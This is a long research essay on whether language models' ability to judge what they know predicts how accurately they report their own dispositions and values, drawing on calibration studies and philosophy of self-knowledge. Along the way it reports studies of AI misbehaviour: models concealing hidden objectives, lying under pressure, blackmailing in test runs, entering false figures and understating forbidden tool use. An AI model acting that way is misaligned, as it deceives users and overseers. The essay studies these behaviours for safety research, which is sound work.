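Suppose that the factual and disposition scores have a correlation of 0.5, and that each has a correlation of 0.7 with a measure of general ability. The partial correlation between the two scores, controlling for ability, is then (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02. Ability would account for nearly all of the apparent link.

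Such a study would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and more if many of them came from the same few developers. With 18 models, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

No published study seems to have tested whether the two kinds of failure go together. Blandfort and Pawar come closest, because they asked the same models to forecast both their exam accuracy and their behaviour. In the preliminary data, models that saw the exam questions seemed to have specific information about their own results, but this advantage did not reappear in the final test. Nine models are too few to show whether those with worse exam forecasts also gave worse forecasts of their behaviour.

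### Two games with the same questions

Other studies compare factual metacognition with abilities that are at least closer to reporting a disposition. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested 17 models on two games that used the same set of difficult science and obscure factual questions. The models had to act on information about themselves rather than describe themselves, as in experiments where an animal can skip a trial it is unsure about.

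The Delegate Game tests whether a model can act on its confidence:

1. Ackerman asks a model all the questions and records which ones it gets right.
2. In a new conversation, Ackerman shows the model how a teammate did on similar questions.
3. For each question, the model either answers or passes the question to the teammate, with the aim of getting the highest team score.

A model that knows its limits should pass on the questions it got wrong in step 1. Ackerman measured how closely the models' choices followed their earlier successes and failures, after removing the influence of clues such as a question's topic and length. Many models did better than chance, but the highest partial correlation on any question set was 0.3, and few succeeded on all four sets. When Ackerman used the spread of a model's answer probabilities instead of whether it had been right, the best model reached nearly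 0.5.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did better than the stronger teammate would have done alone. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short-answer factual ones. Some other models may have had useful information but not used it. OpenAI's models, for example, nearly always answered too many questions themselves instead of passing them to their teammate.

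The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman shows the model a question from step 1, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. The model can reliably avoid repeating itself only if it can work out what it would have said. Because a model sometimes changes its answer anyway, Ackerman also runs a neutral version, in which the prompt blames a lost transmission and asks the model to choose again. The score is

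lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its lift is 30/80, or 0.375. A perfect score is 1, and the best models scored about 0.5.

A model could also raise its score by guessing, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for these strategies in ten models on the multiple-choice questions. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of questions that none of the strategies could explain.

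The same models didn't always do well at both games. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the two games with fewer models, gives more detail about how individual models did at delegating:

| Model | Delegate Game (earlier report) | Second Chance Game (2025 paper) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Better than chance on all four sets | Passed every check on both sets |
| GPT-4.1 | Clearly weaker than GPT-4o | Passed every check on both sets |
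| DeepSeek | Better than chance on all four sets | No reliable lift on science, and failed a check on factual questions |
| Grok 3 | Better than chance on all four sets | Reliable lift on both sets, but answered more erratically |

Ackerman concludes that anticipating an answer is a separate skill from judging confidence, and a rarer one. The evidence suggests this but is incomplete. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful delegator, was not among the ten models that Ackerman checked for other strategies. Newer models also tended to do better at both games, so the two sets of scores might be correlated across all 17 models only because both rise with general ability.

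It is also unclear how the models succeed at the Second Chance Game. They changed their answers more often when they had been unsure the first time. If they were working out their earlier answer and avoiding it, this should have been easiest when they were almost certain to give that answer, so they may not be simulating themselves in any straightforward way.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict single answers. GPT-4o might avoid repeating "C" without being able to predict how often it gives in to a user. Naphade and colleagues found that success at one self-prediction task doesn't readily transfer even to others.

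### Confidence and a stable self-image

A benchmark that covers more kinds of self-knowledge might seem to provide the missing comparison. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, scored 18 models on 15 abilities. Six of them concern what a model knows or says about itself:

| Ability | Task | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-evaluation | Answer a hard question and state a confidence | Low calibration error |
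| Knowledge boundary | Say whether it can solve a hard question | "Yes" when it gets the question right and "no" when it gets it wrong |
| Minimal self | Answer questions such as whether it needs three meals a day | Answering as a program, not as a person |
| Self-recognition | Tell its own writing from a person's | Correct choices |
| Self-image | Name its favourite flower, ice cream and so on, ten times each | Giving the same answer every time |
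| Meta-reporting | Rate itself on a questionnaire about metacognition | High ratings |

The self-image score is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, averaged over the questions:

stability = Σ p²

A model that names lavender as its favourite flower all ten times scores 1. If it names lavender six times and rose four times, it scores 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52.

This score measures whether a model gives the same answer, not whether the answer is true. In Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy test, Llama's forecasts were very stable, at zero for every subject, but they were wrong. When Li and colleagues ask about a favourite flower, they don't compare the answer with any choice the model makes, so they can't tell whether it is inaccurate.

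The other self-awareness scores don't measure the accuracy of disposition reports either. The question about three meals a day has the same right answer for every language model, so a model can answer it without knowing anything about itself in particular. Self-recognition does concern the individual model, but recognising a piece of writing is different from predicting behaviour. On the questionnaire, a model gets the best score by rating itself highly, whether or not those ratings are accurate.

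The correlations between the benchmark's 15 abilities range from −0.70 to 0.91. Self-image is negatively correlated with most of the others and with the overall score. A model that names different favourite flowers may have no favourite, so these correlations don't show that models with better factual metacognition know themselves less well.

Li and colleagues also publish each model's average metacognition score and a self-awareness score that seems to include only the knowledge-boundary test. Across the 18 models, the two scores correlate at only about 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had the highest knowledge-boundary score but the second-lowest metacognition average.

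The low correlation is weak evidence that the abilities are separate. The metacognition average includes the self-rating questionnaire and a test of whether a model can list the facts it used to solve a problem. The knowledge-boundary score also depends heavily on how often a model answers that it can't solve a question. A model that gets only 20% of a set of hard questions right could score 80% by giving that answer every time.

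### When measures of factual self-knowledge disagree

Even tests that concern only factual knowledge can rank models differently. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) compares two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on seven kinds of multiple-choice test. The larger model's confidence in individual answers was better calibrated, and it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But its average confidence on each kind of test was a worse guide to which kinds it did best on.

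A disposition, like accuracy on a subject, is a rate across many cases. If a model can judge single answers well and still misjudge which subjects it is good at, its confidence in single answers may be a poor guide to how well it would predict its dispositions. Two models are too few to show how common this is.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models on questions from eight subject areas and on tasks that combined those areas. On the combined tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% right. Wang also tested, in 11 models, whether good calibration in one area carried over to tasks that implicitly required the same skill. The transfer scores were between 0.019 and 0.175, which Wang interprets as almost no transfer.

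Wang's main experiment tested whether models act on what they know about their weaknesses. Each task had two parts that required different skills, and a model could attempt a part itself or hand it over, for example to a tool. Wang counted how often a model attempted a part in one of its weak areas and got it wrong. Giving models their own calibration scores did not significantly reduce these failures. A separate system that used the scores to decide what the model could attempt reduced the failure rate from 60.0% to 14.3%.

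Part of that reduction is automatic, because a model can't fail at a part that the system stops it from attempting. The scores alone didn't help, which is more informative, because the models had accurate information about themselves in the prompt and still didn't use it well. A model that attempts too much may therefore have the relevant self-knowledge, and a poor result in a game like Ackerman's doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

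### Whether confidence training carries over

Training experiments have an advantage over comparisons between models because researchers change one ability in a model and see what else changes. If many kinds of self-report depended on a single skill, improving one should improve the others.

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two confidence tasks. In the rating task, a model answers a question and gives its confidence as a percentage. In the comparison task, it sees two questions and says which one it is more likely to get right. To make the training data, they asked the model each question several times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. For the rating task, they used past accuracy to convert this consistency into a target percentage. For the comparison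 task, they treated the question with the more consistent answers as the correct choice.

The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia, but GPT-4.1-mini's ratings also improved on some other subjects. On medical questions, its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 and its calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.18. On legal questions, its calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.20, although the small rise in AUROC could have been due to chance. On questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC rose but its calibration error worsened from 0.10 to 0.18.

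Improvement on one task didn't carry over to the other. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained only on comparisons, its ratings on medical questions had an AUROC of 0.69, no better than before. Training on ratings didn't improve its comparisons either. Training on both tasks raised the AUROC for medical ratings to 0.79.

The models' accuracy hardly changed, so they hadn't learned more medicine or law. They had become better at expressing how consistent their answers were. But the improvement is very narrow if it doesn't even help a model identify which of two questions it is surer about. Better forecasts of how often it would lie under pressure would be much more surprising, although Steyvers and colleagues didn't test that.

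Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn higher rewards. One of their rewards is

reward = v − (p − v)²

Here v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer brings a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence, but only 0.01 at 10%. The model's average score is highest when it states its true chance of being right.

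Wu and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and then tested it on obscure factual questions. Its calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer questions right. The training therefore made its confidence more accurate in a very different subject without teaching it the missing facts. But a model that is nearly always wrong can have a low calibration error by giving every answer low confidence.

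These results are more encouraging than Wang's, but Wang tested whether existing calibration carries over between tasks, while Steyvers, Wu and their colleagues tested whether improvements from training do. In both training studies, the model still had to state its confidence that an answer was right in the new task.

### From admitting errors to admitting hidden objectives

Researchers have also tested whether training on factual questions carries over to something closer to reporting a goal. In self-report fine-tuning, a model trains on short conversations in which its first answer to a factual question is wrong about half the time. The user then asks whether the answer was honest, and the model learns to confess if it was wrong and stand by it if it was right. The technique's developers found that this training also made models more likely to reveal hidden objectives, which the training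 conversations never mentioned.

In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested whether it matters where the wrong answers come from. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 on the same questions with different wrong answers. Some versions learned to confess to answers that GPT-4.1 never gave when sampled (off-policy training), and others learned to confess to mistakes it had made (on-policy training).

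The researchers then tested the models as tutors with a secret instruction to get the user either to visit a link or to share an email address. When asked about hidden objectives, the off-policy model almost always admitted to having one, and it rarely claimed to have one when it didn't. The on-policy model did much worse. The off-policy model was also the only one that reliably revealed its objective in reply to open-ended questions.

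The results were similar when the researchers gave the models a wrong answer to defend and told them to conceal the mistake. The off-policy model confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the on-policy model, the difference was 5 points, about the same as for the original GPT-4.1.

This training made the model more candid but didn't improve its self-knowledge. The tutor's objective was in its instructions, so the model could report it without discovering anything about itself. If a model had acquired a goal in training and had no description of it to read, being more willing to confess would help only if the model could also identify the goal.

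Off-policy training also made the model much less reliable about facts. On questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the off-policy model answered wrongly 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the on-policy model and 9% for GPT-4.1 itself. Half of the first answers in the training conversations were wrong, so the model learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. Chaurasia and colleagues therefore recommend the technique only for auditing, where developers can question a specially trained copy and then discard it.

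The on-policy model was better than the off-policy model at admitting its real factual errors but worse at admitting hidden objectives. When the researchers showed each model a wrong answer that it tended to give, the on-policy model rejected it 47% of the time and the off-policy model 27% of the time.

That is the closest these experiments come to a direct comparison, and it goes against the idea that the two failures always occur together. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one base model and most of the training was done only once. The test of the models' own mistakes also used only wrong answers, so a model that rejected its own answers indiscriminately would have done well too.

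Chaurasia and colleagues don't know why the off-policy version transfers better. They suspected that GPT-4.1 believed its own mistakes, and that confessing to them therefore taught it to say things it considered false. To test this, they compared training on mistakes it made about 13% of the time with training on mistakes it made about 65% of the time. The two resulting models were almost equally poor at revealing hidden objectives, so the strength of the belief probably doesn't explain the off-policy version's advantage.

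### Training models to explain what they do

Training a model to explain its behaviour could improve its self-knowledge more directly. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue, but more recent work covers a wider range of behaviour. In that work, an AI agent looked for surprising replies to ordinary users' prompts, then edited each prompt until it found the cause of the reply. In one case, a model kept misreading a short piece of code because two variables had misleading names, and renaming them almost eliminated the error.

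The researchers used thousands of these cases to train two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both models improved at this. They also became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer to an exam question, although the training data had not targeted hints. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Only the larger model became noticeably better at saying when a hint had influenced it.

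Here the models learned to predict the effects of prompts more accurately. But this knowledge wasn't exclusive to each model, since Llama predicted the smaller Qwen model's behaviour just as well after training on the same cases. The experiment didn't test whether the training also improved the models' confidence in factual answers.

The training experiments differ in what they improved and how far the improvement spread:

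| Training | What improved | Where it carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Rating confidence | Reports of uncertainty | Some new subjects, but not comparisons between questions |
| Stating confidence in mathematics | Calibration | Factual questions |
| Confessing to wrong answers | Willingness to admit things | Hidden objectives, mainly with off-policy training |
| Predicting the effects of edits | Knowledge of what changes behaviour | Hints in exam questions |

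None of these studies shows that improving a model's judgment of what it knows makes its reports of its ordinary tendencies more accurate. The confession experiment goes furthest beyond factual questions, but what carried over was the model's willingness to disclose information it already had.

### Whether people have one skill or several

Psychologists have asked a similar question about people, which is whether those who are better at telling when their memories are right are also better at telling when they have correctly judged what they just saw. Some experiments have found no relationship between the two abilities, and others have found a modest one. People's general level of confidence tends to be more consistent across tasks than their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

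*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that someone who is always confident may seem to have good metacognition if the task is easy. To distinguish constant confidence from self-knowledge, researchers need questions of varied difficulty and a measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

Even a strong relationship in people wouldn't settle the question about models. Participants in the memory and vision experiments judge whether an answer is right, but they aren't asked to forecast how they will behave. People also have lasting memories of what they have done, while a language model normally starts each conversation without any record of earlier ones.

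### Why a parallel is not a correlation

Factual confidence and disposition reports nevertheless go wrong in similar ways, in that both mostly reflect what models have in common. Moran and Whiting found that a model's judgement of how hard a question is predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. Blandfort and Pawar found that, where models' descriptions of their tendencies varied at all, the descriptions agreed with each other far more than with each model's own behaviour.

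Both kinds of answer are also generally too high or too low. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares the stated confidence of six models on a task that involved judging an author's age. Average confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Only Claude Fable 5 was reliably more confident when right, and the correlation was just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when wrong. Stated confidence was a better predictor of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

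Bias in disposition reports usually makes a model look better behaved than it is. This bias can occur without overconfidence about what the model knows. When Blandfort and Pawar's models had only a description of each test, they understated both how often they would use a forbidden tool and how accurate they would be on exams.

These similarities are between averages, so they don't show that the two kinds of failure are correlated. A correlation would mean that models worse than others at judging what they know also tend to be worse at reporting their dispositions. Most people can neither juggle nor speak Finnish, but knowing that someone can't juggle barely helps us guess whether they speak Finnish.

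Suppose that researchers tested four models (the figures are invented):

| Model | AUROC of factual confidence | Correlation between forecasts and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.15 |

All four models have imperfect factual metacognition and report their dispositions poorly, but the correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. A developer who learned that model A had the worst factual metacognition would have no reason to trust its disposition reports less than model D's.

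Even if the two failures aren't correlated across models, they could share a cause. Models learn from similar text, and very little of it describes the particular model being trained. This could weaken both kinds of self-knowledge to a similar degree across models, in which case comparing models wouldn't reveal the shared cause. Researchers could test for it by training one model on a large, varied record of its own successes, failures and behaviour, then checking whether both kinds of report improve on questions the record doesn't cover.

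## The argument from factual misjudgement to misreported values

Nobody has measured whether models that misjudge their knowledge also misreport their values, but we might still be able to argue from one failure to the other. The argument would go something like this:

1. Language models often misjudge what they know.
2. Models use the same capacity to judge what they know and to report their values.
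3. If that capacity fails at judging knowledge, it will also fail at reporting values.
4. So models' reports of their values are unreliable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it could be true even if a premise is false. The poor forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar collected are direct evidence for a similar conclusion, so a flaw in the argument wouldn't be a reason to trust the models' reports.

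### Mistakes about the world and mistakes about oneself

Models are often overconfident, and lack of knowledge isn't always the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in answers that appear as their own with their confidence in answers that come from a user. For some wrong answers, the models' confidence was close to zero when the answer came from a user, but up to 60% when the same answer appeared as their own. Lack of knowledge can't explain that gap, because the models could tell that the answer was wrong when it came from a user.

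The premise is only that models often misjudge what they know. That is true even if some models are well calibrated and many others can still tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

The premise that language models misjudge what they know covers both mistakes about the world and mistakes models make about themselves. Only the second kind gives us much reason to expect models to misreport their values. A model that trusts an answer more because the answer is its own is making a mistake about itself, while one that confidently names Sydney as the capital of Australia may simply be wrong about Australia.

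### Whether one capacity does both jobs

The best case for the second premise comes from philosophy. In his half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), Alex Byrne argues that people know all their mental states in broadly the same way. If we had separate ways of knowing our beliefs and our desires, we would expect some people to lose one and keep the other. Someone might, for example, know her beliefs as the rest of us do but have to work out what she wanted by watching her own behaviour. Byrne says such cases don't seem to occur.

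Different kinds of self-knowledge do seem to be partly separate in language models. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict single replies, the models improved greatly at that but hardly at all at predicting their own tendencies. *Internal experience machines*, an annotated reading list on AI introspection, describes research suggesting that even judging whether one knows something involves separate mechanisms, one for recognising a familiar name and another for retrieving facts about the person. A mechanism for recognising names could help a model report that it has never heard of someone, but it wouldn't help the model work out whether it puts honesty above kindness.

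A defender of the premise could reply that the shared capacity is more general, such as the ability to put internal information into words. Some models' activations predict their errors better than their stated confidence does, and the same difficulty in verbalising information might affect reports of values. This is possible, but it makes the premise much weaker. Blandfort and Pawar list eight points at which a self-prediction can go wrong, including reading the question, accessing information about itself, and turning that information into an answer. Two kinds of report could share one of these steps but usually fail at different ones.

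### Reporting a belief and judging whether it is true

Even if a single method did both jobs, it could do one well and the other badly. This is easiest to see on the transparency account of self-knowledge, which Byrne defends. On this account, you find out what you believe by considering the world rather than looking inward. In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, someone asked whether they think there will be a third world war answers by thinking about politics, just as they would if asked whether there will be one.

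Byrne treats this as an inference:

p, so I believe that p

If I infer "I believe a war is coming" from "a war is coming", my conclusion is true, because I can't draw it without already believing the premise. The inference still looks like a very bad argument, since the fact that a war is coming is no evidence that I believe it is. It works even when the belief is false and I have no good reason for it. For example, if I believe a fortune-teller's claim that I will meet a beautiful stranger, I can correctly report that I believe it.

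In a footnote, Byrne compares this with another inference:

p, so I know that p

A model that infers that it knows p from the fact that it believes p will be wrong whenever p is false. For example, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia would be right to say that it believes this but wrong to say that it knows it. Overconfidence is roughly what we would expect from a model that treated all its beliefs as knowledge, but its reports of those beliefs could still be excellent. This counts against the third premise as well as the second, because a capacity that fails at judging knowledge need not fail at reporting beliefs.

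The inference guarantees a true report only if the model has the belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an argument that a single statement is not enough to attribute a belief to a model, and that its answers must also meet conditions such as coherence and use. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital but sends a tourist to Canberra to see parliament, it is unclear which belief it should report.

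The account doesn't require a model to monitor its own activations. Singh and colleagues say their criticism of introspection experiments applies only to claims of inner monitoring, and that models could more easily meet the standard for transparent self-knowledge.

### From beliefs to values

Byrne thinks the method extends to desires. To find out whether I want to go to a concert, I consider whether going would be desirable. A model could answer questions about its values in the same way, by reasoning from "honesty matters" to "I value honesty". It would need only a view about honesty, and its training text contains a lot about honesty.

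A model's report of its values should be accurate when the same judgement guides both the report and the behaviour. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend an awkward truth. If the model recommends telling the truth because it judges that honesty matters more than comfort here, the same judgement would let it report accurately which of the two it puts first when it gives advice.

A model could report its values accurately even if those values were bad. *Can you train a model to notice its own training artifacts?* points out that a model with the wrong values from training may notice no conflict and have nothing to hide, because its sense of its own values is a product of that training. But if such a model had learned to overvalue flattery, it might judge flattery to be kind and useful, and say that it valued it. Its report would be accurate even though its judgement of flattery was mistaken,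 just as the model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia can accurately report that belief.

The method fails when judging something valuable doesn't lead to acting on it. Byrne discusses someone who knows that going to a dinner party would be best but is too listless to go. That person can't infer an intention to go from that judgement. Similarly, OLMo-3-7B said that a hospital worker should record an honest figure, but entered a false one when told that it was the worker. If it had answered a question about its values by considering what was right, it would have said that it valued honesty.

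Other philosophers doubt that the method extends as far as Byrne thinks. In *Why Transparency Undermines Economy*, Baker reports Lauren Ashwell's objection that the method doesn't explain how we know our desires unless Byrne adds assumptions, which would make his account less simple. In *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, Gertler (2011) argues that the method doesn't even give us knowledge of our dispositional beliefs, the ones we hold when we aren't thinking about them. Considering a question may also create a new belief instead of revealing an old one.

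That is a serious problem for values, which are dispositions too. A model asked whether privacy matters more than openness may form its view on the spot. A developer would then learn what the model concludes when asked, which may have little to do with how it handles private data during a task.

### What training rewards

The strongest argument for the third premise is that factual questions ought to be easier for models than questions about their values. A developer can grade a factual answer and reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know. *Introspection in LLMs* speculates that this kind of training leads models to form internal signals of confidence. A developer can't grade "I value honesty" against an answer key, and Blandfort and Pawar say that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. If models misjudge what they know despite getting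 feedback, we might expect them to report their values even less accurately without it.

But developers can write down the values they want a model to have and train the model on that description, which they couldn't do for every fact it knows. Anthropic, for example, has published a constitution describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including data that helps it learn the document itself. If the training also gives a model those values, the model could describe them correctly even though it judges its own knowledge poorly.

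In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say a key risk of training on documents about the constitution is that the model learns the description of the values but not the values themselves. They found that documents taught the constitution's contents better than chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. Their explanation is that a model might learn from such chats that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about this subject.

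In one test, training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% of runs. If the resulting model said that it would never blackmail anyone, its statement would be closer to the truth than before the training, but still false.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) shows how a model can learn to make a fluent statement about itself from a small amount of data. Šekrst studied two families of small models with public training data. Stock denials of consciousness were almost absent from the huge body of text used in early training but common in the much smaller set of example conversations used later. Šekrst argues that a model's statement is evidence of the state it reports only if the statement is about that model and the state helped cause it. A trained denial of consciousness is therefore no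 better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

A trained statement of values has the same problem, because training can produce the statement whether or not the model acquired the value. The model may still have the value it states, since the same training aims at both, but the developer learns little from a report that repeats the training data. A report that departed from the training data would be more informative, for example if a model trained to describe itself as impartial reported favouring one side.

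### Values that a report helps to bring about

A model can also be trained on a description of its values before it has them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

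Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) goes further, suggesting that Claude's commitment to safety and ethics may be partly a matter of choice and self-interpretation, not just a fact that was already there. It also says that Claude's current conduct may not yet fit those ideals.

This is similar to Richard Moran's version of the transparency account, on which self-knowledge is mainly a matter of making up one's mind. Gertler reads Moran as concerned mostly with our authority over our beliefs and our responsibility for them, not with how we find out what they are. On this view, a model that says "I value honesty" is partly making a commitment, and it can make the statement true by keeping that commitment.

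Elizabeth Anscombe's exam example, which Byrne discusses, shows how easily we can confuse a commitment with a forecast. Someone who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be estimating their chances or announcing a plan to fail. A model that denies it would use a forbidden tool may likewise be stating a policy. If the model then uses the tool, its denial was wrong as a forecast, but it may also have been a sincere statement of a policy that the model didn't keep.

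Factual calibration has little bearing on whether a model keeps its commitments. Saying that I know the capital of Australia doesn't help make me know it, so answering factual questions gives a model no practice at keeping commitments. Models also have limited means of keeping a commitment, since the next conversation normally starts without it unless developers add it to the instructions or training data.

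### Ignorance, bias and insincerity

A false report of values can have at least three causes: ignorance, bias and insincerity. A model is ignorant if it lacks the information needed to answer correctly. It is biased if something pushes its answers in one direction, such as towards whatever makes it look good. It is insincere if it says something it takes to be false.

A model with a secondhand picture of itself can seem to have self-knowledge that it lacks. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, Kate's therapist wrongly tells her that she resents her mother, and she sincerely believes it. A model that has read a lot about how AI assistants behave may be in the same position. Factual miscalibration is some evidence of this kind of ignorance if it arises because the model can't use information about itself, but not if the model simply doesn't know much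 about a subject such as geography.

A general self-favouring bias is a more plausible link between the two failures. Models give higher confidence to an answer when it is their own, and they predict better behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. No experiment has tested whether one bias produces both results, and training could have created two separate biases.

Factual miscalibration has the least to do with insincerity. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured lying separately from being wrong:

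1. They put a model under pressure to make a false statement, for example in a press release.
2. They asked the model about the same fact three times without the pressure, and counted it as having a belief only if its answers were consistent.
3. They counted a lie if the statement under pressure contradicted the belief, whether or not the belief was true.

The ten models with exact reported rates lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Accuracy isn't the same as calibration, but the result shows that a model's beliefs can become more accurate without the model becoming more honest about them.

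It would be hard to run the same test on values. Ren and colleagues could find out what a model believed about the poverty rate by asking it neutrally, but a researcher who wanted to know what a model believes about its own values would have to rely on another self-report. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that when researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true, they have no working definition of honesty for it. Blandfort and Pawar add that an invented answer, a sincere but secondhand one and a consistent lie can all look the same in a transcript. Researchers would need to look inside the model to tell them apart.

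### The argument as evidence

The second and third premises are too doubtful for the argument to prove its conclusion, but factual miscalibration could still be evidence that a model misreports its values. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely a model's ability to judge what it knows is related to its ability to report its values.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's reports of its values are unreliable (all the figures in this example are invented). If one capacity does both jobs, 80% of models with unreliable reports are badly calibrated on facts, compared with 20% of models with reliable reports. The developer tests the model and finds that it is badly calibrated. By Bayes' rule, the chance that its reports are unreliable is now

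(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the two capacities are independent, half the models in each group are badly calibrated, and the result changes nothing. A developer who isn't sure should average the two cases. If s is the probability that one capacity does both jobs, the chance of bad calibration is 0.5 + 0.3s for models with unreliable reports and 0.5 − 0.3s for the others:

| Probability of a single capacity | Bad calibration if reports are unreliable | Bad calibration if reports are reliable | Chance that reports are unreliable after the test |
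|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| 20% | 56% | 44% | 56% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The existing experiments favour the lower rows, because training that improves one kind of self-report has mostly failed to improve others.

The update would also be small if nearly every model were badly calibrated. If bad calibration occurred in 95% of models with unreliable reports and 90% of the rest, finding it in a model would raise the chance that its reports are unreliable from 50% to only about 51%. A developer who had already seen the model forecast its own behaviour badly might start at 90%. With a 20% probability of a single capacity, a bad result on the calibration test would raise that to about 92%.

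### Whether good calibration would justify trust

If bad calibration is evidence against a model's reports of its values, good calibration must be evidence for them. In the same example, a good calibration result would reduce the chance that the reports are unreliable from 50% to 20% if the model certainly used the same capacity to judge what it knows and to report its values, but only to 44% if there were a 20% chance that it did.

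This inference draws on a reasonable hope that accurate self-report will generalise. *Internal experience machines* describes a proposal to train models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, in case the ability carries over to questions that nobody can check. Factual confidence is one of the easiest things to check. But the proposal depends on the model learning a general way to introspect, and a model can instead become well calibrated by learning which questions are hard for every model.

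*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that models' ability to judge what they know carries over only partly, even among factual questions. Moving from trivia to values would be a much larger change than moving from one kind of factual question to another.

Calibration also doesn't ensure that a model acts on what it knows about itself. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. A model might likewise report accurately that it is 60% sure of an answer, then give that answer to a patient as fact while claiming to value caution.

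A well-calibrated model could also lie about its values, or repeat a description of them from its training that never became true. A sample of its choices would be better evidence. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* reports that, for every model tested, estimates of accuracy on a task improved as the researchers checked more examples of that task. Once a developer has checked how often a model chooses honesty when honesty puts it at a disadvantage, they have much less to learn from how well it judges its answers to trivia questions.
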